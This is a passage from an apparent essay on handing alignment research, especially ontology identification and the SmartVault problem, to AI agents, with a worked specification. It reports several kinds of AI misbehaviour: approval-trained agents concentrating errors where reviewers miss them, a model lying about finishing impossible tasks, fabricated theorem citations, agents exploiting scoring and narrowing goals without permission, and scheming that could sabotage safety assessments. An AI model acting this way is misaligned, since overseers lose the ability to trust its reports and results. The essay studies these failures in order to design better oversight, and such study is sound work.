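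Mathematicians also had ways to repair the statements. For Erdős-75, two other papers recorded what Erdős had meant, and experts could recognise the right version when they saw it. The programmers who wrote about carbon had no view on whether to include carbon-14, so nobody can look up what they meant.

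## Who can judge an answer that has no formal check?

Lean can reject a faulty proof, but it cannot assess an essay arguing that some feature of a network corresponds to "diamond", or a new proposal in the builder–breaker game. People have to judge such answers, perhaps with help from other AI systems. They will make mistakes, and it matters a great deal whether those mistakes are random or follow a pattern that an AI system can learn.

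### The argument for undetected errors

Bowkis and colleagues describe a laboratory that uses each generation of AI agents to research the safety of the next. The research feeds into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next generation is not scheming. Bowkis and colleagues assume that the agents doing the research aren't scheming, and so aren't trying to sabotage the assessment. Their argument has five steps.

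1. The assessment depends on fuzzy tasks in which human judgement is systematically flawed. Nobody can safely release a powerful system just to see whether it does harm, so researchers test substitutes, such as its honesty in an evaluation, and judge how much these reveal.
2. Developers train agents on human approval. Where the judges make predictable mistakes, approval rewards answers that contain those mistakes.
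3. The remaining errors are therefore concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to notice.
4. In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors. In alignment, the event that exposes one may be the release of a dangerous system.
5. A laboratory could therefore review its research carefully, find it convincing, and release a system that is not safe.

An example with invented numbers shows how the second and third steps work. Reviewers approve all of an agent's right answers, 5% of its answers with an obvious error, and 90% of those with a subtle error. Training on approval then makes the agent better at avoiding obvious errors but no better at finding right answers.

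| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 100 | 100 |
| Answers with an obvious error | 800 | 400 |
| Answers with a subtle error | 100 | 500 |
| Answers that reviewers approve | 230 | 570 |
| Share of approved answers that are right | 43% | 18% |

Even before training, 90 of the 130 wrong answers that pass review are subtle errors, and the same would be true of people's work. Training makes this worse while the approval rate more than doubles, so someone who watched only that rate would think the agent had improved.

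Some steps have better support than others. For the first, Bowkis and colleagues point to the history of science. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travels through an invisible "aether", until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 persuaded them otherwise. Researchers have also documented that current agents produce convincing false proofs and oversell unfinished work. But the third step is an inference from how training works. Bowkis and colleagues do not measure whether errors have moved towards reviewers' blind spots, and they concede that many current errors are fairly easy to catch. They say only that AI research "could" contain more errors after review than equivalent human work.

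They give further reasons to expect this, also mostly conjecture. For instance, agents may make mistakes that don't resemble human ones, or rely on concepts that people don't have. The second case is another ontology identification problem, because the reviewer must try to work out what the agent's argument is about.

Correct results can also support a wrong conclusion. Suppose ten papers support a concept mapping, and each has a 30% chance of being misleading. If those chances are independent, the probability that all ten mislead is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. If the papers share an assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and all mislead when it is, that probability is at least 10%. Somebody has to notice the shared assumption before the arithmetic can account for it.

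### Relying on work that people can check

The plan that Bowkis and colleagues criticise draws partly on two more hopeful essays from 2025. Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* divides alignment research into empirical, formal and conceptual work. Experiments and proofs are easier to check than conceptual arguments, and Carlsmith hopes that progress on the easier kinds will help with the hardest. For example, automated experiments could show how training on one task affects behaviour on another, which would help people judge when to trust an agent's conceptual work. Ontology identification needs all three. Swapping activations in a network is empirical, proving a theorem about natural latents is formal, and deciding what "correspond" should mean is conceptual.

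Joshua Clymer's *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?* argues that truth-seeking can carry over from tasks that people can check to harder tasks that they can't. An agent that looks for flaws in its own work whenever someone could find them might also look when nobody could.

However, easy tasks give the same reward to an agent that looks for the truth and one that looks for whatever the reviewer will accept. These agents correspond to the direct translator and the human simulator, except that they are researchers rather than reporters. Bowkis and colleagues add that nobody can measure how well truth-seeking carries over to hard tasks without some way to score those tasks. They suggest experiments on tasks that experts can judge but laypeople cannot. A developer could train an agent using only lay judges, then ask experts whether its work was honest and correct. If it was, that would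 support Clymer's view, but only for tasks that experts can judge.

John Wentworth raises a different objection, that verifying an insight does not show what was missed. For example, an assistant could point out that the penalty on downstream variables favours the honest reporter in the case of the ripped screen, and a reader could confirm this in minutes. But that check would not reveal the case of the careful robber, which defeats the proposal.

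### Thirty referees and 39 proofs

First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, tests AI systems on problems that people have solved but not published. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports the second round, which gave four systems ten problems and a limit of 24 hours. A technical fault prevented one system from answering one problem, leaving 39 submissions. Thirty experts refereed them, two or three to each submission, without being told which system wrote it. Using the referees' reports, the editors rated five submissions essentially flawless, 12 in need of only minor revisions and three in need of major revisions, and rejected the other 19. Seven problems received at least one passing grade.

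The referees repeatedly noticed that the systems proved routine steps in great detail and passed quickly over the hardest ones. One submission quoted a theorem almost identical to the problem and attributed it to an earlier paper by the man who set the problem, but that paper contains no such theorem. Another cited a result as holding everywhere when it holds only "almost everywhere", a technical term that allows some exceptions. The proof depended on the difference, and Abouzaid and colleagues note that a non-expert would struggle to find the error.

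These errors lie where a hurried reader would miss them, as the argument for undetected errors predicts. A simpler explanation is that a system is most likely to fail at the hardest step. The referees found the errors, but they had advantages that a judge of ontology identification would lack. They were specialists in the problem's field, and somebody had already solved the problem.

Experts can still disagree. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses the same submissions to test AI proof checkers. It leaves out one system, whose proofs had many errors, and keeps only the 16 of the remaining 29 or 30 proofs on which the referees agreed. Some of the disagreements were mild, as when one referee called a proof flawless and another asked for clearer wording.

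A developer may be an even less reliable judge of its own system. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that in the first round the company initially thought its proof for the second problem was probably correct. It changed its mind after reading the organisers' commentary and analysis by other mathematicians.

Careful refereeing is also hard to do for a large number of papers. In October 2026 OpenAI released more than 700 papers that claimed to solve at least 372 problems, and only 127 of the solutions came with a formal proof, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). At First Proof's ratio of referees to submissions, 700 papers would need about 540 referees, and many of these papers run to over 100 pages. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that the company soon withdrew three papers, all without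 formal proofs. That count includes only errors that someone had already found.

First Proof's third round changed the incentives. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a wrong solution could receive a negative score for correctness, while a blank or openly partial one received zero. If a correct solution earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, a system should submit a solution only when it is more than 50% confident. Without the penalty, it should submit anything that has a chance of passing. The rule gives systems a reason to admit failure, but only if the referees can recognise a wrong solution.

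### Proofs of false statements

Two of the rejected submissions in the second round, both from the same system, argued for the wrong answer. One tried to prove that a certain mathematical structure does not exist, although it does. The other was for a problem about matroids, which are abstract models of independence. Technical faults had corrupted parts of the system's run, so it may not be typical.

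Both problems were neutral questions. *BrokenMath* (2025), a benchmark by Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, tests how models respond when the request itself contains the mistake. They altered competition problems so that the statement to be proved was false. Even the best model tested, GPT-5, went along with the false statement 29% of the time. Bowkis and colleagues cite a newer OpenAI finding that GPT-5.5 lied about finishing impossible coding tasks in 29% of samples. The tasks are too different for the matching figures to mean anything, but the later model evidently had a similar fault.

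The wording of a request may encourage this. OpenAI's prompt for First Proof included the instruction "do not return until a complete proof is achieved". In October, OpenAI told the model in its prompt that it was meant to resolve each problem, even if it was open. Such instructions may produce more effort, and the October results suggest that they can work. But they also leave the model no acceptable way to report that a statement is false or that its attempt has failed.

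A neutral question allows either answer. One First Proof problem was whether a certain space is contractible (roughly, whether it can be shrunk to a point). The mathematicians who posed it had spent two or three hours trying to prove a related claim before they looked for a counterexample and found one immediately. All four AI systems also found counterexamples. By contrast, someone who asks for the part of a model that corresponds to "ghost" has already assumed that there is one.

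### Research questions without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on questions whose answers have no proof. They took the central question from each of two unpublished machine-learning papers and gave it to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of API credit. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions. They rejected both, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

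The questions were open-ended but not especially vague. One was whether researchers can break down, measure and control a language model's "personas", or stable patterns of behaviour, by changing its weights. It specified three products: a method for shifting behaviour, evidence about whether the shifts are independent, and a test of their effect on some behaviour the agent had not trained for. The other called for a detector that would raise an alarm when a certain kind of model became less accurate on new data. It listed the detector's inputs and excluded methods that would work just as well on other kinds of model.

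The condition for success was loosely specified. The alarm had to sound when accuracy was "materially worse", but no number defined "materially". More generally, the agents had to write a paper good enough for a leading conference, a standard that experts can apply much more easily than they can write down.

Both agents began with reasonable ideas, then rejected them after small experiments on artificial or hand-picked data. The agent working on the detector tried several signals from inside the model without success, and concluded that no such signal would work. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this "proof by example". A specification could have required realistic data, but a rule for when to abandon an idea would be hard to write. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that the agents had to produce a paper, which may have encouraged the negative conclusion. When they repeated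 the detector experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, most of the same faults appeared.

The reviewers easily found these faults, so the study is no evidence that the worst errors already escape experts. Kirgis and colleagues also searched the agents' logs and code for results hidden or misrepresented to support a stronger conclusion, and found none. But the reviewers had spent months on the same questions, and few judges will be so well prepared. The reviewers also knew that an AI system had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. Two papers are too few to show how often such reviewers would miss something.

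### Can an AI system play the breaker?

An AI breaker can fail by missing a real fault or by raising a false objection. The rate of false objections is easier to measure, because an expert only has to read the objections. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), an AI judge flagged 29 errors in machine-written proofs and two experts confirmed 26 of them, so about 10% of the objections were false. In some of the false ones, the judge had compared a proof about square numbers with a human proof that also covered cubes, and objected that the cubes were missing, although the statement to be proved mentioned only squares. A breaker may likewise reject an ELK proposal for failing to do something the specification doesn't require.

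Measuring how many errors a checker misses requires proofs whose errors are already known. The test set in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* has 16 proofs, 13 flawed and three correct. A checker that rejected every proof would be right about 81% of them, so the test also records the individual errors that the referees found. The rate of false objections is still hard to estimate because, with only three correct proofs, each one a checker rejects raises the rate by 33 percentage points.

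The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues also received AI reviews, which show a similar problem. The reviewer built into the system never recommended accepting a draft. Both papers deserved rejection, but this doesn't show that the reviewer had good judgement, because one that rejected every paper would have given the same result. Its reports contained most of the experts' main criticisms but listed them among many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Another reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave its recommendations too much weight.

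These breakers attacked proofs and experiments. A counterexample to an ELK proposal must also be plausible, and people have no agreed way to judge plausibility, so an AI breaker could raise far more objections than anyone could settle. It would be most useful when its objections are concrete enough for a person to check alone, like the careful robber counterexample. One possible test is to give an AI breaker the winning proposals from ARC's contest and count how many of ARC's counterexamples it finds. The model may have been trained on the answers, so new variants of the proposals would make a fairer test.

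Debate is a more structured version of the same idea. Two AI systems argue about an answer until their disagreement comes down to one step, and a person judges that step. This can save a lot of reading if the step is easy to judge. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that every step will be, since some are fuzzy. They also point out that debate suits deductive arguments, where one wrong step is enough to make the argument fail. Debate does not yet have a good way to combine many uncertain results that share assumptions.

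### Errors that builder and breaker share

Asking the same model to check its work many times helps only if its mistakes vary. The system in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) writes 128 proofs of a problem and checks each one 64 times with the same model. It accepts a proof only if at least 60 checks produce a usable result and every usable result is an approval. If the model had an independent 50% chance of overlooking an error each time, the chance of overlooking it 60 times in a row would be 2⁻⁶⁰, or about one in 10¹⁸. But if the model accepts the same false step every time, 60 checks are no more likely to catch the error than one. Choosing among 128 proofs then favours those with errors the model consistently misses. The researchers score the final proofs with a separate jury of models, which can catch some of these errors.

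First Proof contains an example of a shared error. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro answered a probability question using two lemmas that don't appear in the sources it cited for them. A UCLA system built on the same model relied on a very similar pair of lemmas with the same fault, and the referees found an explicit counterexample to one of them. The UCLA system's attempt cost $637, compared with $16 for the single ChatGPT query. A breaker built on that model might well have accepted both proofs.

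Mixing models may help. A third system, ProofCouncil, also relied mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro but made limited use of models from Google and Anthropic, and its answer to the same problem passed. According to *ProofCouncil* (2026), the system passed six of the nine problems it completed, while the single query passed four of those nine. ProofCouncil cost about $350 per problem, compared with $12 for the single query, so the extra models may not explain the difference.

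Anyone who uses several models also needs to check that each one returned a judgement. *Viva La Vida* (2026) describes a case in which an AI system wrongly claimed to have solved a problem, and the records showed that Gemini, GPT and Claude had all rejected its proof. Claude had returned a technical error, which the software stored as a rejection. The error did no harm because the proof was wrong, but only two models had independently judged it.

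Models from different companies have also learned from much of the same human writing, so they may share concepts as well as mistakes. If a proposal fails only for a predictor whose concepts no human text describes, every available breaker could overlook the failure for the same reason.

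## What would a specification fit to delegate look like?

A judge's job is easier if the problem's author has already settled what the judge must decide. The example below presents four drafts of a specification for the SmartVault. Its setting and numbers are invented.

Suppose engineers have built a computer simulation of the vault and trained a neural network, the predictor, on it. The predictor uses recent footage and a planned sequence of actions to forecast ten minutes of video and the readings of a scale under the pedestal. The simulation also logs the position of every object, so the engineers can look up where the diamond really is.

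### Drafts one and two

Draft one is a single sentence: "Find how the human concept 'the diamond is in the room' is represented in this predictor."

An assistant collects 1,000 ordinary runs, in which either nobody comes or a robber takes the diamond in full view. It trains a linear probe on one layer of the predictor. The probe tracks whether the camera will show a diamond, and it gives the right answer every time because in these runs the camera shows a diamond exactly when the room contains one. A network that forecasts video has to represent what the camera will show, so this is also the easiest thing for a probe to find.

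In draft two, the author asks for a function that computes, from the predictor's activations, whether the diamond is in the room at minute five. The function must also be right when the camera is misleading. The author attaches examples of the first four kinds of run in the table.

| Run | Camera | Scale | Is the diamond there? | Camera probe | Observer with camera and scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
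| Nobody comes | Diamond | Right weight | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A robber openly swaps the diamond for a stone of equal weight | Stone | Right weight | No | No | No |
| A robber plays a recording to the camera and takes the diamond | Diamond | Too light | No | Yes | No |
| Somebody hangs a cloth over the lens | Cloth | Right weight | Yes | No | Yes |
| A robber plays a recording and swaps the diamond for a stone | Diamond | Right weight | No | Yes | Yes |

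The camera probe now fails in two of the four kinds of run, but a function that works out what an observer with both instruments would believe passes all four. This function is the human simulator with better equipment. It fails on the last row, which only combines two tricks from the examples. The author could add that row to the examples, but a function that simulates an observer with a third instrument might then pass.

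### Draft three

The author now adds matched pairs of runs. In both runs of a pair, a robber starts a recording that lasts until minute eight. In one run he swaps the diamond for a stone and escapes, and in the other the vault traps him before he reaches the pedestal. The footage and the scale readings are identical until the recording stops. A function that depends only on what the instruments have shown by minute five must give both runs the same answer, so it is right about exactly one run in each pair and scores 50%.

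The author also limits the function to a weighted sum of the activations at one layer, compared with a cutoff, because a more flexible function might do the observer's reasoning itself. The function must be right in at least 95% of the runs in every group, and the same search on an untrained copy of the predictor must score close to 50% on the pairs.

An assistant returns a function that passes every check but tracks whether a robber has escaped, not whether the diamond is gone. In the simulation, robbers never escape without the diamond and the diamond never leaves without a robber, so the function gives the right answer in every run. Representing the robber's escape would help the predictor, because the camera will show a trapped robber when the recording stops. The permitted form doesn't exclude this function, and the untrained copy doesn't expose it.

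### Draft four

New runs can repair this fault. In some, a robber escapes with nothing, and in others he throws the diamond to an accomplice outside and is still in the room when the recording stops. But the author may have missed other coincidences in the simulation, so draft four includes an instruction for the assistant to report a suspected fault instead of using it to pass.

The author also states the purpose, which is to let the owner reject plans that would leave her unable to recover the diamond. The earlier drafts left open whether the diamond counts as still in the room when the vault has trapped a robber with it in his pack. Given this purpose, it does, because the owner can get it back.

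The author can describe one remaining difficulty but not solve it. An observer who sees the whole forecast, including the minutes after the recording stops, gets every matched pair right. The author can add pairs in which the recording plays to the end, so that no observer of the footage and the scale can tell the two runs apart. But then nothing in the forecast depends on where the diamond is, so the predictor may have stopped tracking it. A score of 50% on these pairs could mean that the function simulates an observer, or that it honestly translates a predictor that doesn't track the diamond. The author therefore asks for the score without setting a pass mark.

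### The finished specification

1. Purpose. The owner will use the answers to reject plans that would leave her unable to recover the diamond.
2. Inputs. The trained predictor, an untrained copy, and 4,000 simulated runs with footage, scale readings, planned actions and the diamond's true position at minute five.
3. Required output. A program that reads the predictor's activations and answers "yes" or "no" to "Is the diamond in the room at minute five?", the code that produced it, and one page on how it might fail. Evidence that no permitted function passes is also an acceptable answer.
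4. Permitted functions. A weighted sum of the activations at one layer, compared with a cutoff.
5. Tests, on 3,000 runs that the assistant has not seen:
   - The function is right in at least 95% of the runs of every kind, except pairs with full-length recordings. The runs include tricks that are absent from the examples. Pairs with short recordings count only if the predictor correctly forecasts what the camera will show afterwards.
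   - The same search on the untrained copy scores at most 60% on the pairs with short recordings.
   - Deleting the direction that the function reads harms the forecast of the last two minutes of those pairs more than deleting a random direction does.
   - The assistant's report gives the score on pairs with full-length recordings, which has no pass mark.
6. Exclusions. Functions that track what the camera shows, what some observer would believe, or whether a robber has escaped. The assistant may not read the simulation's log or the test runs.
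7. Judge. An engineer, named in the document, runs the tests. The owner decides questions of meaning.
8. Open terms. Whether a diamond in the doorway is "in the room", whether a broken diamond counts, and whether the predictor "knows" where the diamond is during a full-length recording. The assistant lists such cases and leaves the decision to the owner.
9. Faults. If a test looks wrong, or an answer could pass without serving the purpose, the assistant stops and reports the smallest example. A confirmed fault counts as a useful result. The assistant also lists any part of the task that it changed or left out.

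A machine can check the form of the function and run all the tests. It can also look for coincidences before anyone starts work, much as provers look for faults in mathematical statements. A program that compared the diamond's position with every other fact in the simulation's log would have found that "a robber has escaped" gave the same answer as the diamond's position in every run of draft three.

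People have to decide whether the tests serve the purpose, whether a reported fault is real, and what to do about the open terms. They must also judge the exclusions, since no test can rule out that a function is tracking some other fact nobody thought to list. This human judgment is the least reliable part of the process. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith calls "humans think about it" a comparatively underpowered way to evaluate research.

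Even a perfect score would not solve ELK, as is true of any test whose answers the experimenters know. It would be evidence that the function works for this predictor and the kinds of trick the engineers thought of, but not for other predictors or other kinds of trick.

### What agents do when something is missing

No specification can state every requirement, so it helps to know which unstated ones an assistant is likely to satisfy. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, collected 60 requirements for three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. They gave three language models prompts that each stated ten of a task's 20 requirements. In 41.1% of cases, a model satisfied an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. The models did so for 70.7% of the requirements about format, but only 22.9% of those that apply under special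 conditions, such as warning travellers about the weather. After a model update, performance also fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of the unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones.

In the vault, the requirement to be right while a recording plays is conditional, and models are bad at guessing conditional requirements. But writing down every such condition may also cause trouble, because models miss more requirements when a prompt states many at once. Yang and colleagues found that models met 98.7% of requirements stated one at a time. When a prompt stated 19 together, GPT-4o met 85.0% and a smaller model 79.7%. Models have improved since then, but Kirgis and colleagues found in 2026 that their research agents still lost track of instructions when the software condensed long working records. Automatic tests avoid some of this because they still run if the assistant has lost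 track of the conditions they check.

Research questions seem to suffer even more from missing details. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, studied agents that search the literature and write long reports. They first compared researchers' first wording of 176 questions with the wording that finally got a satisfactory answer. The first wordings most often left out the scope of the question (45%), a precise technical term (37%) or a preference about the answer (33%). They then removed such details from questions in three benchmarks and scored three agents' answers against the original questions.

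With all these details removed, scores fell by 26% to 65%, depending on the agent and the benchmark. The citations supported the agents' claims about as well as before, so a reader who checked only the citations would have missed the problem. One question was about traps made by the fungus *Duddingtonia flagrans*. When the question mentioned only "a fungus", the agent wrote about other species, and the answer's score fell from 0.75 to 0.25.

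The agents usually showed no sign of noticing missing details. When the question lacked all the details, GPT-5.4 asked for clarification in 13% to 18% of runs, and the other two agents in at most 2%. Sometimes an agent stated an assumption and carried on, but in three of the four conditions those answers lost more quality than answers from agents that noticed nothing. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may notice a gap mainly when it is serious. If so, stating the assumption may not have lowered the quality, but it did not make up for the missing details either.

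The effect also depends on which part of the instructions is missing. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, adapted 48 practical computer tasks by removing the goal, context or constraints or making them vague. They tested five models with each of four harnesses, the software that supplies a model's context and runs its tools. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 20,160 runs. A run succeeded only if the agent finished the original task and broke none of its constraints, including any omitted from the instructions.

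| What the instructions lacked | Finished the task | Obeyed the constraints | Did both | Estimate for "both" if someone had answered the agents' questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| The goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| The context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| The constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

For the last column, whenever the agent asked a question, Huang and colleagues replaced that run's result with the same system's average result on the complete instructions. This assumes that the answer would have supplied everything missing.

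Agents that weren't told the constraints finished as many tasks as before, but broke a rule in every one. The violations are partly due to the test's design, because the environments contained tools for forbidden actions and the agents couldn't know which rules applied. They could have asked, though, and the small estimated gain implies that they did in roughly one run in twenty. An author who forgets to state the goal will probably notice, but one who forgets an exclusion may not, because the finished work can look fine, like the function that tracked the robber's escape.

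### Questions and fault reports

Asking questions helps an agent when somebody knows the answers. Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) took 500 real software problems and had a language model shorten the descriptions in *Ambig-SWE* (first titled *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering*). An agent received the full description, the short one, or the short one along with a simulated user who had read the full one. Telling the agent to question this user raised success by up to 74% compared with the short description alone. Claude Sonnet 4 regained 89% of its performance on full descriptions, and Llama 3.1 70B regained 54%.

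Without such instructions, the models almost never asked. In a separate test, Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave agents full or short descriptions at random and let them choose whether to ask questions. When the prompt merely allowed questions, Claude Sonnet 4 asked nothing about 44% of the short descriptions. When the prompt called questions critical to success, this fell to 18%, and the model still rarely asked about full descriptions. Qwen 3 Coder never asked under any of the prompts. When required to ask, it used about six questions per problem but got little more information than Claude, which explored the code first and asked about four.

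These results may overstate how much questions would help with ontology identification. The simulated user had the complete description and said when a detail wasn't in it. The author of a concept mapping has no complete description, and could only reply "I don't have that information" to a question about carbon-14.

Agents may also be least likely to ask about the vaguest parts. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) reports that agents asked more often as the target of an instruction became less clear, for example which of several failed jobs to delete. As the intention became vaguer, Claude Code with the Haiku model asked in 30%, 34% and 63% of runs, before falling to 50%. The paper suggests that a missing target gives the agent a question somebody can answer, such as "Which one?" An assistant given draft one might therefore ask which predictor to examine but never ask what "represented"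 means. The list of open terms addresses this by stating the questions in advance. An author who rewards questions should also penalize needless ones, as is done in HiL-Bench, a benchmark described in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026).

There is some evidence that agents will report faults. *Infinity Machine* (2026), an account of research agents that improve their own methods, describes several that found mistakes in the operator's software. One noticed that two test files were identical, and others noticed that the program for checking answers crashed. But agents also exploited the scoring in four incidents, and in two they had described the exploit in their reports before the operator noticed it. Reading the reports is worthwhile, but the agents that disclosed an exploit still used it. This is why the vault specification requires the assistant to stop as well as report.

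An author can plant a fault to test whether an assistant follows that instruction. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) does this for programming. If the written task implies that a function should return 4, an altered test requires 5, so an agent can pass only by violating the task. In the vault, the engineers could reverse the correct answer for a few runs and see whether the assistant reports the contradiction or finds a way to fit the reversed answer.

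### How much to leave open

A reasonable argument for looser statements is that whoever writes a problem may have framed it badly. De Blanc asked for the best pair of maps between two whole models. Wentworth and Lorell got further by asking when one agent can be sure that another can express a concept. An assistant that followed de Blanc's wording exactly could not have made that change. A capable assistant may know more of the relevant mathematics than its client and see a better question.

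Some evidence supports giving assistants this freedom. According to Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers*, agents made much more progress when each began from a different starting point, even a vague one. Without these, they all quickly settled on similar ideas. In an example from Wen and colleagues, making a question vaguer by replacing "sodium hydroxide" with "a base" and "zeolite" with "a mineral adsorbent" raised the answer's score from 0.59 to 0.84. They caution that one example doesn't show that vaguer wording helps in general.

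The argument against letting an assistant change the problem is that it may choose one it can solve. *Into the Unknown* (2026) tested nine agents on open scientific problems with detailed specifications, no time limit and up to five attempts. None of the 105 submissions fully met the scientists' standards. The researchers examined the records of 64 submissions and found agents that ran fewer experiments than the task required, substituted an easier comparison, narrowed the objective without permission, or accepted weak checks of their own work. A vaguer specification would have made these changes harder to detect, because nobody could have compared the work with what the specification's author had asked for.

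Finding a better question also takes judgement that agents have not reliably shown. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study struggled to find a new approach after experiments contradicted their first ideas, and they were poor at recognising which aspects of the question would lead to a worthwhile result. The study was small, and newer systems may do better.

Anthropic's finding is about starting points. All its agents pursued the same numerical score, so they could explore freely while the condition for success stayed fixed. It seems sensible for an author to leave the method similarly open while stating the tests and exclusions exactly. If an assistant thinks the tests measure the wrong thing, it can propose new ones for somebody to approve before it tries to pass them.

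### Proposing, attacking and solving

An author can also make finding a better question a separate task. One assistant proposes a definition, another looks for flaws in it, and a third solves a version of the question that nobody may change during the work.

A proposed definition can be short. For the vault, it might read: "The function is right if its answers match the diamond's true position in every run whose ending the predictor forecasts correctly." A judge can read this in a minute and compare it with a few known cases, without assessing any experiments.

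An attack can be a single case, such as one where the robber always escapes with the diamond. The judge only has to decide whether the case is possible, whether it satisfies the definition, and whether the result is plainly wrong. A person can often do this without knowing how the attacker found the case.

The solver then works on a problem with a score, which is the kind of work where agents have the best record. For example, Chen and colleagues had their agents reduce faults that public benchmarks already measured. The solver can still exploit the tests, but it cannot choose them.

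The division also reduces the amount of reading. Suppose 20 assistants receive draft one and each returns a 30-page report based on its own interpretation. The judge has to read 600 pages, and few of the results will be comparable. If the 20 assistants each write a one-page definition, and others then write ten half-page attacks on the best few, the judge reads 25 pages before anyone runs a large experiment.

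Mathematicians use a similar division for questions that ask for a value, such as the smallest number with some property. In *Formal Conjectures*, the solver supplies the number and then proves that it is correct, so a reader can judge the answer and the proof separately. The proof checker can confirm the proof, but it would also accept the useless answer "the smallest number with that property", which is correct by definition, so a person still has to look at the answer.

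Separating the work has drawbacks. People often discover what is wrong with a definition by trying to use it. The missing conditions in Erdős-978, for example, emerged when people tried to write it in Lean. A solver who must not question the definition may spend weeks on a problem that one experiment has shown to be badly posed. The solver may also violate an exclusion that looks arbitrary because they don't know the reason for it. And the hard part of ontology identification may lie between defining the correspondence and finding it, as Christiano and colleagues feared when they warned against studying difficulties separately. In that case, each assistant may leave the hard part to another.

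The author can recover part of what the separation loses by giving the solver the rejected definitions and the cases that defeated them. The solver should also be able to send the problem back by identifying a concrete fault in it. The author then publishes a new version and keeps the old one, as the maintainers of *Formal Conjectures* do. Someone other than the solver has to approve the change, or the solver could replace a difficult definition with an easy one. That person also needs to limit the number of rounds, since an attacker can always ask about one more kind of robber.
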